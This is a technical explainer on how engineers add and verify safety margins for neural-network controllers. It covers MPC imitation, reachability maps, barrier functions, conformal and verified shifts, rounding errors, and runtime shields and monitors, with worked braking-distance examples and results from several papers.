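Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the plant to find the best sequence of actions that respects all limits, applies the first action, and then plans again from the new state. This optimisation can be too slow for fast plants, so engineers train a network to imitate its results. The network makes small errors, which can cause it to violate a limit if the plan runs right along that limit.

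The remedy is to optimise under stricter limits and train the network on those plans. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, work out how much stricter they must be for nonlinear plants. Let ē be the largest error in any action of the copied plan. The action limits shrink by ē. For the state limits, let L_u be the most by which a unit change in the action can move the next state, and L_x the same for a unit change in the current state. After i steps the copied plan is at most

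δ_i = L_u · ē · (1 + L_x + L_x² + … + L_x^(i−1))

away from the optimal one, so the state limit for step i shrinks by δ_i.

The plan must also end in a region around the target where a simple linear controller is known to work. That region shrinks too, so that a slightly displaced final state is still in the original region and returns to the smaller one in one step.

This ensures that the optimiser still has a solution at the next step. One solution is the old plan with its first action dropped and one action from the linear controller added at the end. The network's error has displaced the state, and the displacement grows to at most L_x^i · L_u · ē after i more steps. This bound equals δ_(i+1) − δ_i, so even after this displacement, each state of the old plan fits the limit that applies one step earlier. By induction, the system stays within the real limits as long as the network's error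 stays below ē.

The test system has two state variables and one action, all limited to ±2. With ē = 0.00026, L_x = 1.20 and L_u = 0.27, the deviation after the full five-step plan is at most about 0.0005, and the stricter limits removed almost no starting states. But the bound grows quickly with the length of the plan. Over 50 steps, the same formula gives about 3.3, which is more than the limit of 2, so no permitted states would remain.

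#### How likely the error bound is to hold

Yu and colleagues test, rather than prove, that the network's error stays below ē. They draw 100,000 random starting states, run the network from each and compare its plans with the optimiser's at every step until the state reaches the final region. In 90.95% of runs, the error stayed within the bound throughout. A statistical inequality implies, with 99.999% confidence, that this would happen with a probability of at least 90.47% from a new starting state drawn in the same way. With 1,000 starting states, that lower bound would be about 84%. If a network passes, the procedure repeats the check on new starting states so that the result does not depend on a lucky first sample.

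The theorem may therefore not apply to up to 9.5% of starts. In a separate test, all 500,000 runs reached the target without breaking a limit. That result alone puts the failure rate for random starts below about 6 in a million, at 95% confidence, so simulation gives much stronger evidence than the theorem. Both rely on an exact plant model and perfect measurements.

Yu and colleagues chose the small error bound to meet a stability condition. Even for a system with two state variables, they needed six million solved optimisation problems and a network with eight hidden layers to reach it. The network computes an action in 0.028 milliseconds on average, compared with 2.06 milliseconds for the optimiser.

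### A margin set by hand

Engineers also choose margins by judgement. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) trains controllers to recommend insulin doses and meals in a diabetes simulation. Each controller is trained on one patient and tested on others. A filter forecasts the patient's glucose for the next two hours under each candidate action and makes an action less likely if the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL, which is 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit.

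The paper's theorem is that if, with probability 1 − α, the forecast is never more than ε too high, then a threshold of 70 + ε keeps glucose above 70 with at least that probability. The paper does not derive its value of ε = 10 from this condition, and it gives no α for it. The value is roughly twice the forecaster's root-mean-square error of 4.42. In a test on unseen patients, the mean error was above 10 in five of nine patient groups and about 30 for children with type 1 diabetes.

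The filter also does not meet the theorem's conditions. It makes risky actions unlikely but does not forbid them, and it switches off its forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80 because they caused too many corrections in that range.

The margin still helped. Among unseen patients with type 1 diabetes, it cut low-glucose events from 12.4% to 5.5% for controllers trained with the CPO method and from 13.3% to 4.0% for those trained with PPO-Lag, but only from 11.3% to 10.2% for those trained with CUP. Kwon and colleagues also tried fixed rules without forecasts. Because glucose has both a lower and an upper limit, this cruder margin cut CPO's low-glucose events to 1.8% but raised its high-glucose events from 0.3% to 7.1%.

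### The margins compared

| Margin | What is assumed | Where it holds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified shift | The plant model is right and the verifier is sound | Every input in the stated range | A search that can grow exponentially with the network |
| Conformal margin | New cases resemble the calibration cases | A chosen share of new cases | At least (1 − α)/α calibration runs |
| Lipschitz margin | L is a true upper bound | Every input within R of a test | Tests that grow exponentially with the number of inputs |
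| Parameter radius m/L | L bounds the effect of parameter changes | The checked scenarios, for changes shorter than m/L | Checking the first controller and bounding L; updates are then cheap |
| Trajectory robustness | Every condition changes by less than the robustness value | One trajectory | One pass along the trajectory |
| Tightened MPC limits | The model is exact and the copying error stays below ē | Starts from which the optimiser has a solution and the error bound holds | Millions of solved plans, and limits that shrink with plan length |
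| Hand-set threshold | Forecast errors stay below the chosen gap | No stated range, unless someone bounds the errors | Almost nothing to set; forecasts at every decision |

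## How are learned maps of the safe states corrected?

A stopping distance describes one car and one obstacle. For a landing rocket or three cars crossing paths, engineers often train a network to score every state instead. The score is positive if the system can still avoid harm from that state and negative if it cannot. The network is a map of the safe states, and their border is where the score is zero.

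### Two kinds of score

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* is a theory that scores a state by the outcome of the best possible control. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest unsafe state, counted as negative inside the unsafe set. The safety value function is

V(x) = the largest value, over all ways of controlling the system from x, of the smallest l along the motion.

In the braking example, the best control is full braking and the gap is smallest at the end, so V = d − v²/12 for a gap d and speed v.

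A *control barrier function* h has to meet a weaker condition. Wang and colleagues define h as zero or positive only in permitted states. In each state where h is zero or positive, some available action must keep it from falling faster than α(h), where α is zero at zero and grows with h. Taking such actions keeps h from becoming negative, as does the condition of Hsu and Tsukamoto described earlier, which is the case α(h) = γh. A plant has only one value function but many barrier functions, most of which mark fewer states as safe than the value function does. For the braking car, d − v²/6 is also a barrier function, but it requires the gap that a car with half the braking power would need.

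Engineers use both kinds of score in a *safety filter*, which lets an ordinary controller run the system until the score gets too low and then overrides the controller.

The value function V solves a known differential equation, which classical programs solve on a grid. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit of this approach at about six state variables. Their example, a five-variable model of a car on a race track, needs a grid of 159 million points. DeepReach, a method by Bansal and Tomlin, instead trains a network to satisfy the equation at randomly sampled states. This works for larger systems, but the network never satisfies the equation exactly, so the learned score F differs from V.

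### Why a small error matters

The braking predictor p(v) from earlier sections gives the learned score F = d − p(v). At 15 m/s and a gap of 17 metres, F is +2 but the true value V is −1.75, so the map marks the state as safe even though a crash is unavoidable. If the error is never more than 3.75 metres, only states whose true value is within 3.75 of zero can get the wrong label. A safety filter lets the system reach those states because it doesn't intervene until the score is nearly zero.

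The border region also makes up a larger share of the space as the number of state variables grows. The outermost 5% of a ball's radius contains 14% of its volume in three dimensions, but 37% in nine.

The simplest correction is to shift the map's bias by requiring F(x) > δ instead of F(x) > 0, as described earlier. For the braking car, δ = 3.75 removes every false "safe" label. Unlike the local certificate repairs, this shift moves the border everywhere, including where it was already right.

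### Finding the level by simulation

A learned map also provides a policy, which is to take the action that raises the score fastest. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, use this policy to test the map. They define δ as the highest score of any state from which the policy fails. Every state that scores above δ is then safe, because the policy itself keeps the system safe from there. Finding δ exactly would take a search over all states, so they estimate it:

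1. Draw N random states from those that score above the current level (from all states in the first round).
2. Simulate the policy from each one.
3. If any run fails, raise the level to the highest score among the failed starts and go back to step 1.
4. If no run fails, keep the level.

To see what a round without failures establishes, suppose that the policy fails from more than a share ε of the states above the level. A random start then avoids all of these with a probability below 1 − ε, and N independent starts do so with a probability below (1 − ε)^N. To keep the chance of such a false pass at or below β, the engineer needs

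(1 − ε)^N ≤ β, or N ≥ ln(1/β) / (−ln(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁹, this is 20.72/0.0010005, or about 20,700 runs. Lin and Bansal use a looser formula, which gives 75,683 runs for ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, whereas the one above gives 36,823. (Strictly, every round is another chance of a false pass, so the total is at most β times the number of rounds. They typically needed three or four.)

The number of runs does not depend on the number of state variables, so the method can handle systems far too large for a grid. Lin and Bansal tested it on four problems and then simulated a million new starting states from the corrected sets.

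| Problem | State variables | Safe set lost | Failures per million new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car avoiding a circle | 3 | 0% | 32 |
| Car reaching a circle | 3 | 10% | not reported |
| Rocket landing | 6 | not reported | 5 |
| Three cars avoiding each other | 9 | 26% | 5 |

These failure rates are above zero but far below the 1,000 per million that the guarantee allows. The guarantee applies to states drawn uniformly at random from the corrected set, so a system that starts most of its runs near the remaining bad states could fail much more often, as the braking car did when it moved to city streets.

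In another test, Lin and Bansal deliberately stopped training early. The correction rose to 0.37 metres, more than the obstacle's 0.25-metre radius, although most of the map's errors were near one heading. They then trained a second network to predict where failures occur, sorted the states into ten groups by its output and corrected each group separately. This made the safe set 35% larger, with the same guarantee for each group.

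### Allowing a few failures

A single bad state with a high score can raise the level for the whole map. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow k failures among the N runs and accept a weaker guarantee in return. The condition becomes

Σ (N choose i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to k.

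The left side is the probability of at most k failures if the policy fails from a share ε of the states. With k = 0, it is again (1 − ε)^N. They also prove that split conformal prediction gives the same bound.

For the three cars, the number of runs was fixed at about 3.7 million. The largest set without a failure covered 56% of the state space, and at most 0.001% of that set was unsafe. Raising this limit 26-fold, to 0.026%, enlarged the set by almost half, to 81% of the state space. According to the formula, the higher limit corresponds to 731 failures.

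Changing the level cannot produce a useful map if unsafe states have some of the highest scores, because every level then either includes them or excludes nearly everything. To change how the network ranked states, Lin and Bansal retrained it on the outcomes of simulated runs, giving overestimates of safety a thousand times the weight of underestimates. For a limit of 0.01% unsafe states, the safe share of the space rose from 78.2% to 80% for the three cars and from 33.4% to 36.6% for the rocket. For a rocket that also had to avoid no-go zones, it rose from zero to 19%.

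The formula applies to a level chosen before the runs. An engineer who tries many levels on the same runs and keeps the one with the largest safe set may have picked a lucky result. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, test all candidate levels together, so the guarantee still holds after the engineer picks the best one. Their network computes a new map whenever the obstacles change, fast enough for a simulated robot to plan in real time.

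### When the fallback policy is the problem

A higher level makes the filter intervene earlier, which helps only if the policy that takes over is good. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, simulated a scene with ten state variables in which a car has to overtake a slower car without hitting an oncoming one. They trained five maps that differed only in their random starting weights, then compared each map's scores with the outcomes of simulated runs from 10,000 states. They used the differences to compute a conformal margin for each map, meant to be at least as large as the map's overestimate in 94% of cases. The filter overrides the ordinary controller when the next state's score is at or below the margin.

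| Map | Conformal margin | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| No filter | – | 46% |

The maps with larger margins had more violations. A large margin is a sign of a poor map, and a poor map usually comes with a poor policy. With a large margin, that policy also takes control far from danger, in states that were rare in its training. Raising the level changes which states the system visits, so the monotonicity condition for constant shifts fails here. Each figure comes from only 50 runs, so 2% and 4% differ by a single run.

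Tabbara and colleagues also combined the five maps into one filter, which intervenes only if all five adjusted scores are at or below zero, and then follows the policy of the map with the highest score. Violations occurred in 4% of its runs, compared with an average of 8% for the single maps. However, the 94% guarantee does not apply to the combined filter. Each map may overestimate safety in 6% of cases, so the highest of the five adjusted scores may be too high in up to 30% of cases.

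They therefore add a second check by simulating complete runs of the final system from new starting states and counting the failures. The filter doesn't change after these runs, so the check avoids the problem of a margin that changes its own data. But showing that failures are rare takes many runs. For example, two violations in 50 runs would establish with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 12%.

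### Proving a level for every state

*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* replaces the simulated runs with a proof. A constraint solver called dReal proves two bounds on the learned score F. At the end of the time horizon T, F differs from the distance l by at most e₀. At every state and every earlier time t, the error in the differential equation is at most e. The true value is then within

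e₀ + e(T − t)

of F, so an engineer who uses this number as the level δ gets no false "safe" label anywhere in the range.

The bound grows with the remaining time because the errors add up. If the equation held exactly, F would never fall while the system followed the policy derived from F. With an error of at most e, F can fall by at most e per second, or e(T − t) by the end. At that point, F may also differ from the true distance by up to e₀. The system therefore ends safely if F starts above e(T − t) + e₀, and a similar argument covers the moments in between. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) uses this reasoning for scores that err only on the safe side. It proves that the policy derived from such a score keeps the system safe, not just that some safe policy exists.

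The published example uses a network of 16 neurons and a point mass whose state is its position and velocity. After each success, the procedure lowered the target for the total error over one second by 10%. After a counterexample, it resumed training with a tenth of the samples drawn near the counterexample.

| Error bound tried | Answer | Solver time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | proved | 1,367 |
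| 0.27 | counterexample | 22 |
| 0.27, after retraining | proved | 2,735 |
| 0.243 | proved | 5,537 |
| 0.2187 | counterexample | 237 |

Further training could not reach the last target, so 0.243 is the best proved level. This is a large shift, because the function defining the starting set in this example only reaches 0.5 below zero. The solver took nearly three hours in total for a network about a hundredth the size of those that Lin and Bansal tested by simulation. dReal allows a small numerical tolerance, so it can return false counterexamples, but when it finds none, the bound is exact.

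### Training the map to err on the safe side

A smaller equation error allows a smaller shift, but only errors in one direction are dangerous. DeepReach's training penalises both directions equally. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, train the network to err towards "unsafe", with three main changes:

- The network can only subtract from the distance l, so the score never exceeds the present distance to danger.
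- The training penalises the equation error unless it is on the safe side by at least a margin m.
- A further term rewards scores that are no lower than this margin requires, since a map that marks everything unsafe would satisfy the other two.

Without the extra term, training produced a map that marked every state unsafe. The filter then always overrode the ordinary controller, and 35% of runs ended in a collision, compared with 18% without a filter.

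Givens and colleagues prove that an exact solution of the modified equation would never exceed the true value and would be at most mT below it. A trained network is not an exact solution, so they also prove that if the network's equation error on the unsafe side is at most e everywhere, a level of eT is sufficient, as in *CARe*. But they estimate e from 200,000 samples instead of proving it. With 99.9% confidence, the estimate holds for 99% of combinations of state and time.

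ConDR was compared with DeepReach on four problems: two versions of a pursuit between aircraft, three cars avoiding each other, and a quadrotor avoiding a cylinder. The true map is known only for the pursuits, where 8.6% and 7.4% of states are unsafe. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for DeepReach and the second is for ConDR.

| System | State variables | Unsafe states marked safe, before the shift | States marked unsafe, after the shift | Runs with a collision, before the shift |
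|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, relative position | 3 | 0.22% / 0.09% | 11.6% / 9.7% | 8.3% / 4.7% |
| Pursuit, absolute positions | 6 | 1.23% / 0.06% | 12.9% / 9.4% | 11.8% / 9.6% |
| Three cars | 9 | unknown | 37.9% / 24.7% | 12.6% / 4.2% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | unknown | 12.4% / 7.1% | 8.1% / 5.2% |

The starting states in the last column may be unsafe, so no filter could have prevented every collision. But in the six-variable pursuit, when runs against a trained opponent began in states known to be safe, 7.8% still ended in a collision, even though ConDR had mislabelled only 0.06% of the unsafe states. This is probably because the filter takes its action from the slope of the map, and the slope can be wrong where the label is right.

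Givens and colleagues tested whether one-sided training has the same effect as shifting a map's level. They adjusted the level of each map until at most 1% of the unsafe states were marked safe. In the three-variable pursuit, ConDR then marked 8.8% of the space as unsafe and DeepReach marked 9.0%. In the six-variable pursuit, both marked 7.6%, so a shift does nearly as well for the labels alone. ConDR's advantage was clearer when the filter was running. In the three-variable pursuit, DeepReach needed a level of at least 0.03 to avoid all collisions from safe starts, and it then intervened 60% to 80% more often than ConDR did at a level of zero.

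The margin m also allows for errors in the plant model. When the pursuer was faster and the evader slower than the model assumed, the collision rate did not rise until the mismatch was about as large as m. But a larger margin marks more safe states as unsafe.

### Conditions that hold at almost every state

Simulation tests whole runs, so a 99.9% success rate applies directly to the starting states. The sampled error bound in ConDR concerns a condition at single states, but the proof needs that condition to hold at every state along a run. A run can pass through the 1% of states where the error is larger, so the sampled bound does not establish that 99% of the labels are right. Givens and colleagues therefore do not call the shifted map a formal certificate.

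Barrier functions raise the same difficulty. *CPED-NCBFs* (MS, Dsouza and Prakash, 2025) trains a neural barrier function from recordings of an expert controller. The function must be positive on safe samples, be negative on unsafe ones, and not fall too fast along the expert's motion. A Lipschitz margin could extend these three conditions to the states between samples, but it is often very large for a neural network. The paper uses conformal margins instead, as did CP-NCBF, the earlier method it builds on.

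One paper first trains the network with margins of zero, then measures how far it violates each condition on held-out states. A high quantile of these violations becomes the margin for that condition, and the network is retrained until the quantiles are zero or negative or a limit on rounds is reached. Each condition then holds for a chosen share of states, with a chosen confidence. This guarantee applies only to the network that was measured, so each retrained network needs a new check. The paper's text includes that check, but its printed algorithm returns the retrained network without one.

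The margins helped most when data were scarce. The table shows the share of safe runs for a simulated wheeled robot, both with these margins and with a barrier function trained with a fixed margin.

| Margin | 1,000 training samples | 5,000 training samples | 10,000 training samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 90.5% | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| Conformal | 98.8% | 99.1% | 99.4% |

The paper describes a test of 100 runs, so the difference at 10,000 samples is less than one run.

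A bound on every state remains possible for somewhat larger systems than the one in *CARe*. The enumeration-guided training described earlier ended with a verifier's proof for a robot arm with six state variables, though the proof was for a learned model of the arm. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) make the proof part of training for systems with random disturbances. Their certificate is a network whose value is never negative, is at most 1 at the starting states and is at least, say, 20 at the unsafe ones. If its expected rate of change is also negative everywhere outside the unsafe and goal regions, the system has a probability of at least 1 − 1/20, or 95%, of reaching its goal without entering an unsafe state.

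Kong and colleagues divide the state space into cells, compute bounds on the certificate and its expected change in each cell, and train on the worst violation the bounds allow. Once this loss reaches zero, the conditions hold at every state and no separate verification is needed. The number of cells limits the method to about five state variables.

For systems with up to ten dimensions, and possibly more, training adjusts only the last layer's weights, using random samples. With high confidence, the conditions then hold everywhere except in a small region, which more samples can shrink but not remove. The 95% figure follows only if the conditions hold in that region too, and most runs can pass through it even if it is very small.

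## What can make a certified controller unsafe in operation?

With a verified shift of 3.75 metres, the braking predictor is safe at every speed from 0 to 30 m/s. That result assumes the car brakes at 6 m/s², the software adds the shift exactly, the verifier has no bugs and the speed stays in range. If the real car hits an obstacle, at least one of these assumptions was false.

### A plant that differs from the model

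In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, a network drives a car along a single straight lane and chooses at each step whether to brake, hold its speed or accelerate. The start condition requires that the car, braking with the weakest force its brakes guarantee, would stop at least a car's length short of where the car ahead would stop if it braked with the strongest force. The theorem guarantees that braking from any state that meets this condition prevents a collision, whatever the car ahead does within the model's limits.

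The researchers trained a first network in highway-env, a driving simulator. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier N³V found 14,917 regions of unsafe actions. In simulations started from these regions, the car crashed 538 times in ordinary traffic and 3,593 times when the car ahead made an emergency stop. Cars in the simulator rarely brake hard, so the network had seldom encountered emergency stops in training.

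The researchers trained a second, smaller network with much more frequent emergency stops. It also had no crashes in 1,000 runs, but N³V found 11,059 regions of unsafe actions. They simulated each case again with the car braking fully instead of following the network.

| Second network, runs from the unsafe regions | Ordinary traffic | Car ahead brakes hard |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with the network in control | 4,852 | 8,713 |
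| Crashes that happened even with emergency braking | 181 | 40 |

The researchers traced the crashes in the last row, which seem to contradict the theorem, to the simulator. It approximates continuous motion in short time steps. For example, if a simulator holds the speed constant during each step, a car braking from 30 m/s at 6 m/s² stops in 76.5 metres with ten steps per second and 75.15 metres with a hundred. The true distance is 75 metres. With finer steps, the crashes under emergency braking disappeared, but almost all of the network's own crashes remained.

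In this case the error was in the simulator, but the researchers acknowledge that it can be in the model instead. They also found a more serious mismatch. In the simulator's default setting, "brake" lowers a target speed by 5. If a car is travelling at 10 with a target of 20, the command sets the target to 15 and the car speeds up. The proof does not apply to such a car, so the researchers changed the setting and retrained the network.

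The model also limits how fast the car ahead can stop. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s with equally good brakes, and the controller reacts every 0.1 seconds. The proof then allows a gap of little more than 3 metres, because both cars need the same distance to brake. If the car ahead hits a lorry, it stops much sooner and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Rounding errors

Proofs about controllers usually treat numbers as exact, but a chip stores each one in a limited number of bits and rounds after most operations. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends the VerSAILLE method to cover the resulting errors.

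Their introductory example is a robot that drives towards a wall. At distance p, it chooses a speed v for the next T seconds and must satisfy p − Tv ≥ 0. If it can't reverse, the only safe speed at the wall is zero, and any rounding error that makes v positive causes a collision. Stopping earlier does not help, because further errors can move the robot the remaining distance. If the robot can reverse, it can choose a speed for which p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0, where δ is the largest possible error.

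The method has three steps:

1. Check that every state in the invariant has a permitted action that stays permitted after any error up to δ. If some state has none, the engineer may have to revise the control envelope.
2. Verify that the network's output, plus any error up to δ, is a permitted action for every input in the invariant.
3. Use a tool called Daisy to choose how many bits each variable gets, so that the total rounding error provably stays within δ.

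For the braking predictor, the extra margin is δ. If rounding can lower the prediction by at most 1 centimetre, the shift has to be 3.76 metres instead of 3.75. The same approach covers sensor errors, which can require a larger margin. If the speed reading can be 0.1 m/s too low, the shift has to be just over 4 metres.

The first step exposed a flaw in the cruise-control envelope from the original VerSAILLE study. That envelope relied on the car braking at exactly full strength when it had no distance to spare, so slightly weaker braking could cause a crash. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope, proved it safe again and verified the network with an allowance of 1.0 in the acceleration. (The original study set full braking at 100.)

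| Network | Verification with exact numbers (min) | Verification with errors (min) |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous acceleration | 2.0 | 9.3 |
| Cruise control, three actions | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" | 18.9 | 27.5 |
| Aircraft, after "do not descend" | 15.8 | 19.1 |

The last three networks choose the action with the highest score. Where the top two scores are almost equal, a tiny error can change the choice, so the proof has to show that both actions are safe there.

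A larger allowance can let a controller run faster by reducing the number of bits it needs. The robot's controller took 68 processor cycles at 32 bits. With an allowance of 0.25 in the speed, it needed only 17 bits and took 30 cycles. The larger networks gained almost nothing, since the cruise-control networks still needed about 32 bits and the aircraft networks about 42.

### Errors in the tool chain

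A proof that covers rounding depends on more software than one that ignores it. KeYmaera X relies on Mathematica for some of its algebra, and N³V calls three other solvers. Daisy cannot process the loops in a network's code, so Teuber and colleagues wrote programs that unroll the loops beforehand and restore them afterwards. A bug in any of these tools could invalidate the result.

Verifiers do sometimes give wrong answers, as the 2025 verification contest showed. A false "proved" is more dangerous than a false counterexample, which can be caught by running the network on the single input it reports. Vancomycert's proof assistant accepts the verifier's answer as an axiom, so it would accept a wrong answer too.

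Small differences between a specification and the running software can also make a certified controller unsafe. The highway proof assumes that the car brakes when "brake" ties with another action for the highest score. If the software instead picked "accelerate", the proof would not cover those inputs. Such ties are rare in exact arithmetic, but rounding makes them more common. Vancomycert had to deal with a similar detail, the difference between "at most" and "less than".

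The highway researchers also warn about a setting in their simulator that takes the lowest and highest acceleration. If a user enters a list of actions instead, the program spaces the actions evenly between the first two entries without warning. With the list 0, 5, −5, every action would lie between 0 and 5, and the car could not brake.

In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues point out that checking the final code can reveal translation bugs that checking the design misses. However, they found that general-purpose model checkers, which could check the code, cannot handle large networks because there are too many possible states and floating-point calculations are too slow.

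### Inputs outside the proved range

The proof for the shifted braking predictor covers only speeds up to 30 m/s. At 35 m/s, the predictor gives a braking distance of 98.75 metres, but the car needs 102.1 metres to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at about 6.3 m/s. Similarly, the Vancomycert proof covers only patients who weigh 50 to 100 kg.

Software can compare a few numerical inputs with their limits, but someone has to decide what happens when one is out of range. In the highway study, a safety program was designed to act only in states the proof covered. The simulator occasionally produced speeds slightly outside the permitted range. These would have switched the program off, so the researchers widened the program's limits.

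A range check also depends on the sensor's accuracy. If the car travels at 35 m/s but the sensor reads 29, the reading passes the check and the prediction is far too short. Detecting this would take an independent measurement or a bound on the sensor's error.

### Keeping a verified backup controller

An engineer can let an unverified network drive and add a check on each action before the car carries it out. In the highway study, ModelPlex derives this check from the safety proof. A *monitor* brakes whenever the network's action fails the check. A *shield* instead picks the highest-scoring action that passes.

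The car is guaranteed never to collide, whatever the network outputs, if it starts in the invariant and the plant model is right. The check evaluates a formula for one state at a time, so it works for networks too large to verify. The researchers tested it on their first network, which had 14,917 unsafe regions, in 1,000 runs for each kind of traffic. Their presentation gives the following results, with the average reward first and the share of crashes second.

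| Traffic | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.63 / 0% | 16.72 / 0% | 17.63 / 0% |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 5.44 / 99.6% | 16.47 / 0% | 16.47 / 0% |

In ordinary traffic, the monitor reduced the reward by about 5%, while the shield did not reduce it at all.

The backup still depends on the plant model, correct sensor readings and brakes that deliver at least the assumed force. The test version was a Python program without the proofs about compiled code that the VeriPhy tool can provide. Having a simple action that is always safe, such as braking, also helps, but not every system has one. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and withholding insulin can harm a patient.

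### Proving safety for a whole family of plants

A fixed backup rule has to assume the weakest brakes the engineer considers possible. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead proves safety for a family of plants and lets the shield narrow that family while the system runs.

In one example, a train has to stop before a point e. The controller requests an acceleration u, but the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. If θ is at least θ_low and φ is at most φ_high, requesting the strongest braking, −B, slows the train at a rate of at least θ_low·B − φ_high. A train at position x with speed v can therefore stop in time if

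x + v² / (2(θ_low·B − φ_high)) ≤ e.

The proof holds for any correct bounds that leave the guaranteed braking rate positive. Tighter bounds shorten the calculated stopping distance, so any state that the shield had classified as safe remains safe.

The shield gets its bounds from noisy measurements of the acceleration. Suppose only φ is unknown and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². To keep the chance of error at one in a million, the upper bound on φ must be 2.4 m/s² above a single measurement, but only 0.24 m/s² above the average of 100 measurements. Each new bound uses part of a total error budget, so the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 minus that budget. Once the budget is used up, the shield keeps its last bounds.

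A learned policy can decide when to use the budget and which measurements to average, but it must choose the measurements before it has access to their values. Otherwise it could select the most favourable ones, and the error probabilities would be wrong.

Feng and colleagues compared average rewards with no shield, with a shield whose bounds stay fixed, and with the adaptive shield.

| Task | No shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield | Training crashes without a shield |
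|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks, little sensor noise | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on smoother tracks, more sensor noise | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot finding a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither shield allowed a crash in training or testing. However, the guarantee holds only if the environment satisfies the shield's assumptions, so these results do not show what happens when the assumptions are wrong. The engineer still has to know the form of the equations, the distribution of the noise and, for the varying tracks, how quickly the slope can change.

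The unknown quantities also have to stay constant, or vary only in the way the model allows. If the brakes wear out during a run, a bound such as θ_low may become false, and the shield will not loosen it because it only tightens bounds.

### Checking a certificate while the system runs

Verifying a neural certificate for every state can take too long. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) check the certificate only for states the system could reach soon.

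The monitor does not require information about how the controller works. At each step it uses the plant model and the limits on the controller's actions to compute a region that contains every state the system could reach within a chosen time. If that region contains no unsafe states, the system continues. Otherwise the monitor verifies the part of the certificate's boundary that lies in the region, and triggers a fail-safe if the verification fails.

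The checks take time. If a new one starts every 0.1 seconds and must finish before the next, a result can be 0.1 seconds old when it arrives and must remain valid for another 0.1 seconds. Each check must therefore cover the next 5.2 seconds to guarantee 5 seconds ahead at all times. If every check finishes on time, a positive result guarantees that the certificate's conditions hold along the system's path for the chosen period.

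Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulation of one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and 323 runs per certificate. The monitor raised no alarms for two small certificates that full verification had proved correct. For a third certificate, with 16 layers, full verification had revealed an error. The monitor raised an alarm in 5 runs with a look-ahead of 4 seconds and in 181 runs with a look-ahead of 20 seconds. For a fourth, with 8 layers, full verification had timed out after two hours, but the monitor detected violations in 164 runs at the longest look-ahead.

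The third and fourth certificates passed in the same number of runs at every look-ahead, for example 142 runs at 20 seconds. This is probably because the look-ahead region in those runs contained no unsafe states, so the monitor never had to check the certificate. The results also do not show how many alarms were necessary, since the region includes states the satellite would never have visited.

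The guarantee requires every check to finish within the 100 milliseconds available per step. Checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, but an average does not establish that every check finished on time. The monitor also relies on the plant model. Henzinger and colleagues note that a fail-safe may act too late if the system is already close to leaving the safe region.

### Do the extra margins make the controller useless?

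An engineer can add an allowance for each of these gaps. For the braking predictor, these allowances increase the constant shift as follows.

| Allowance, added to those above it | Shift needed (m) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.75 |
| Speed reading up to 0.1 m/s too low | 4.00 |
| Controller checks the gap only every 0.1 seconds | 5.51 |
| Brakes may manage only 5 m/s² | 18.40 |
| Prediction up to 1 cm too low because of rounding | 18.41 |

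With a shift of 18.41 metres, the car could never get within about 18 metres of a stationary car, even at walking pace, so it would be safe but useless in a traffic queue.

Most of this increase comes from uncertainty about the brakes, and measurements can reduce that uncertainty. If data show that the brakes always achieve a deceleration of at least 5.9 m/s², the shift falls to 5.84 metres with all the other allowances still in place. A correction that varies with speed would reduce the unnecessary distance further, because weak brakes matter most at high speed.

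Experiments by Feng and colleagues support this reply. In the train and aircraft tasks, the adaptive shield recovered between 54% and 95% of the reward that the fixed shield had lost. The robot could not cross the river without learning where the bridge was.

Data can narrow the allowances only for quantities that the engineer has modeled and can measure. Neither data nor a larger margin removes verifier bugs. If a car's "brake" command can make it speed up, the engineer has to correct the command or the model, because no extra stopping distance will make that car safe.
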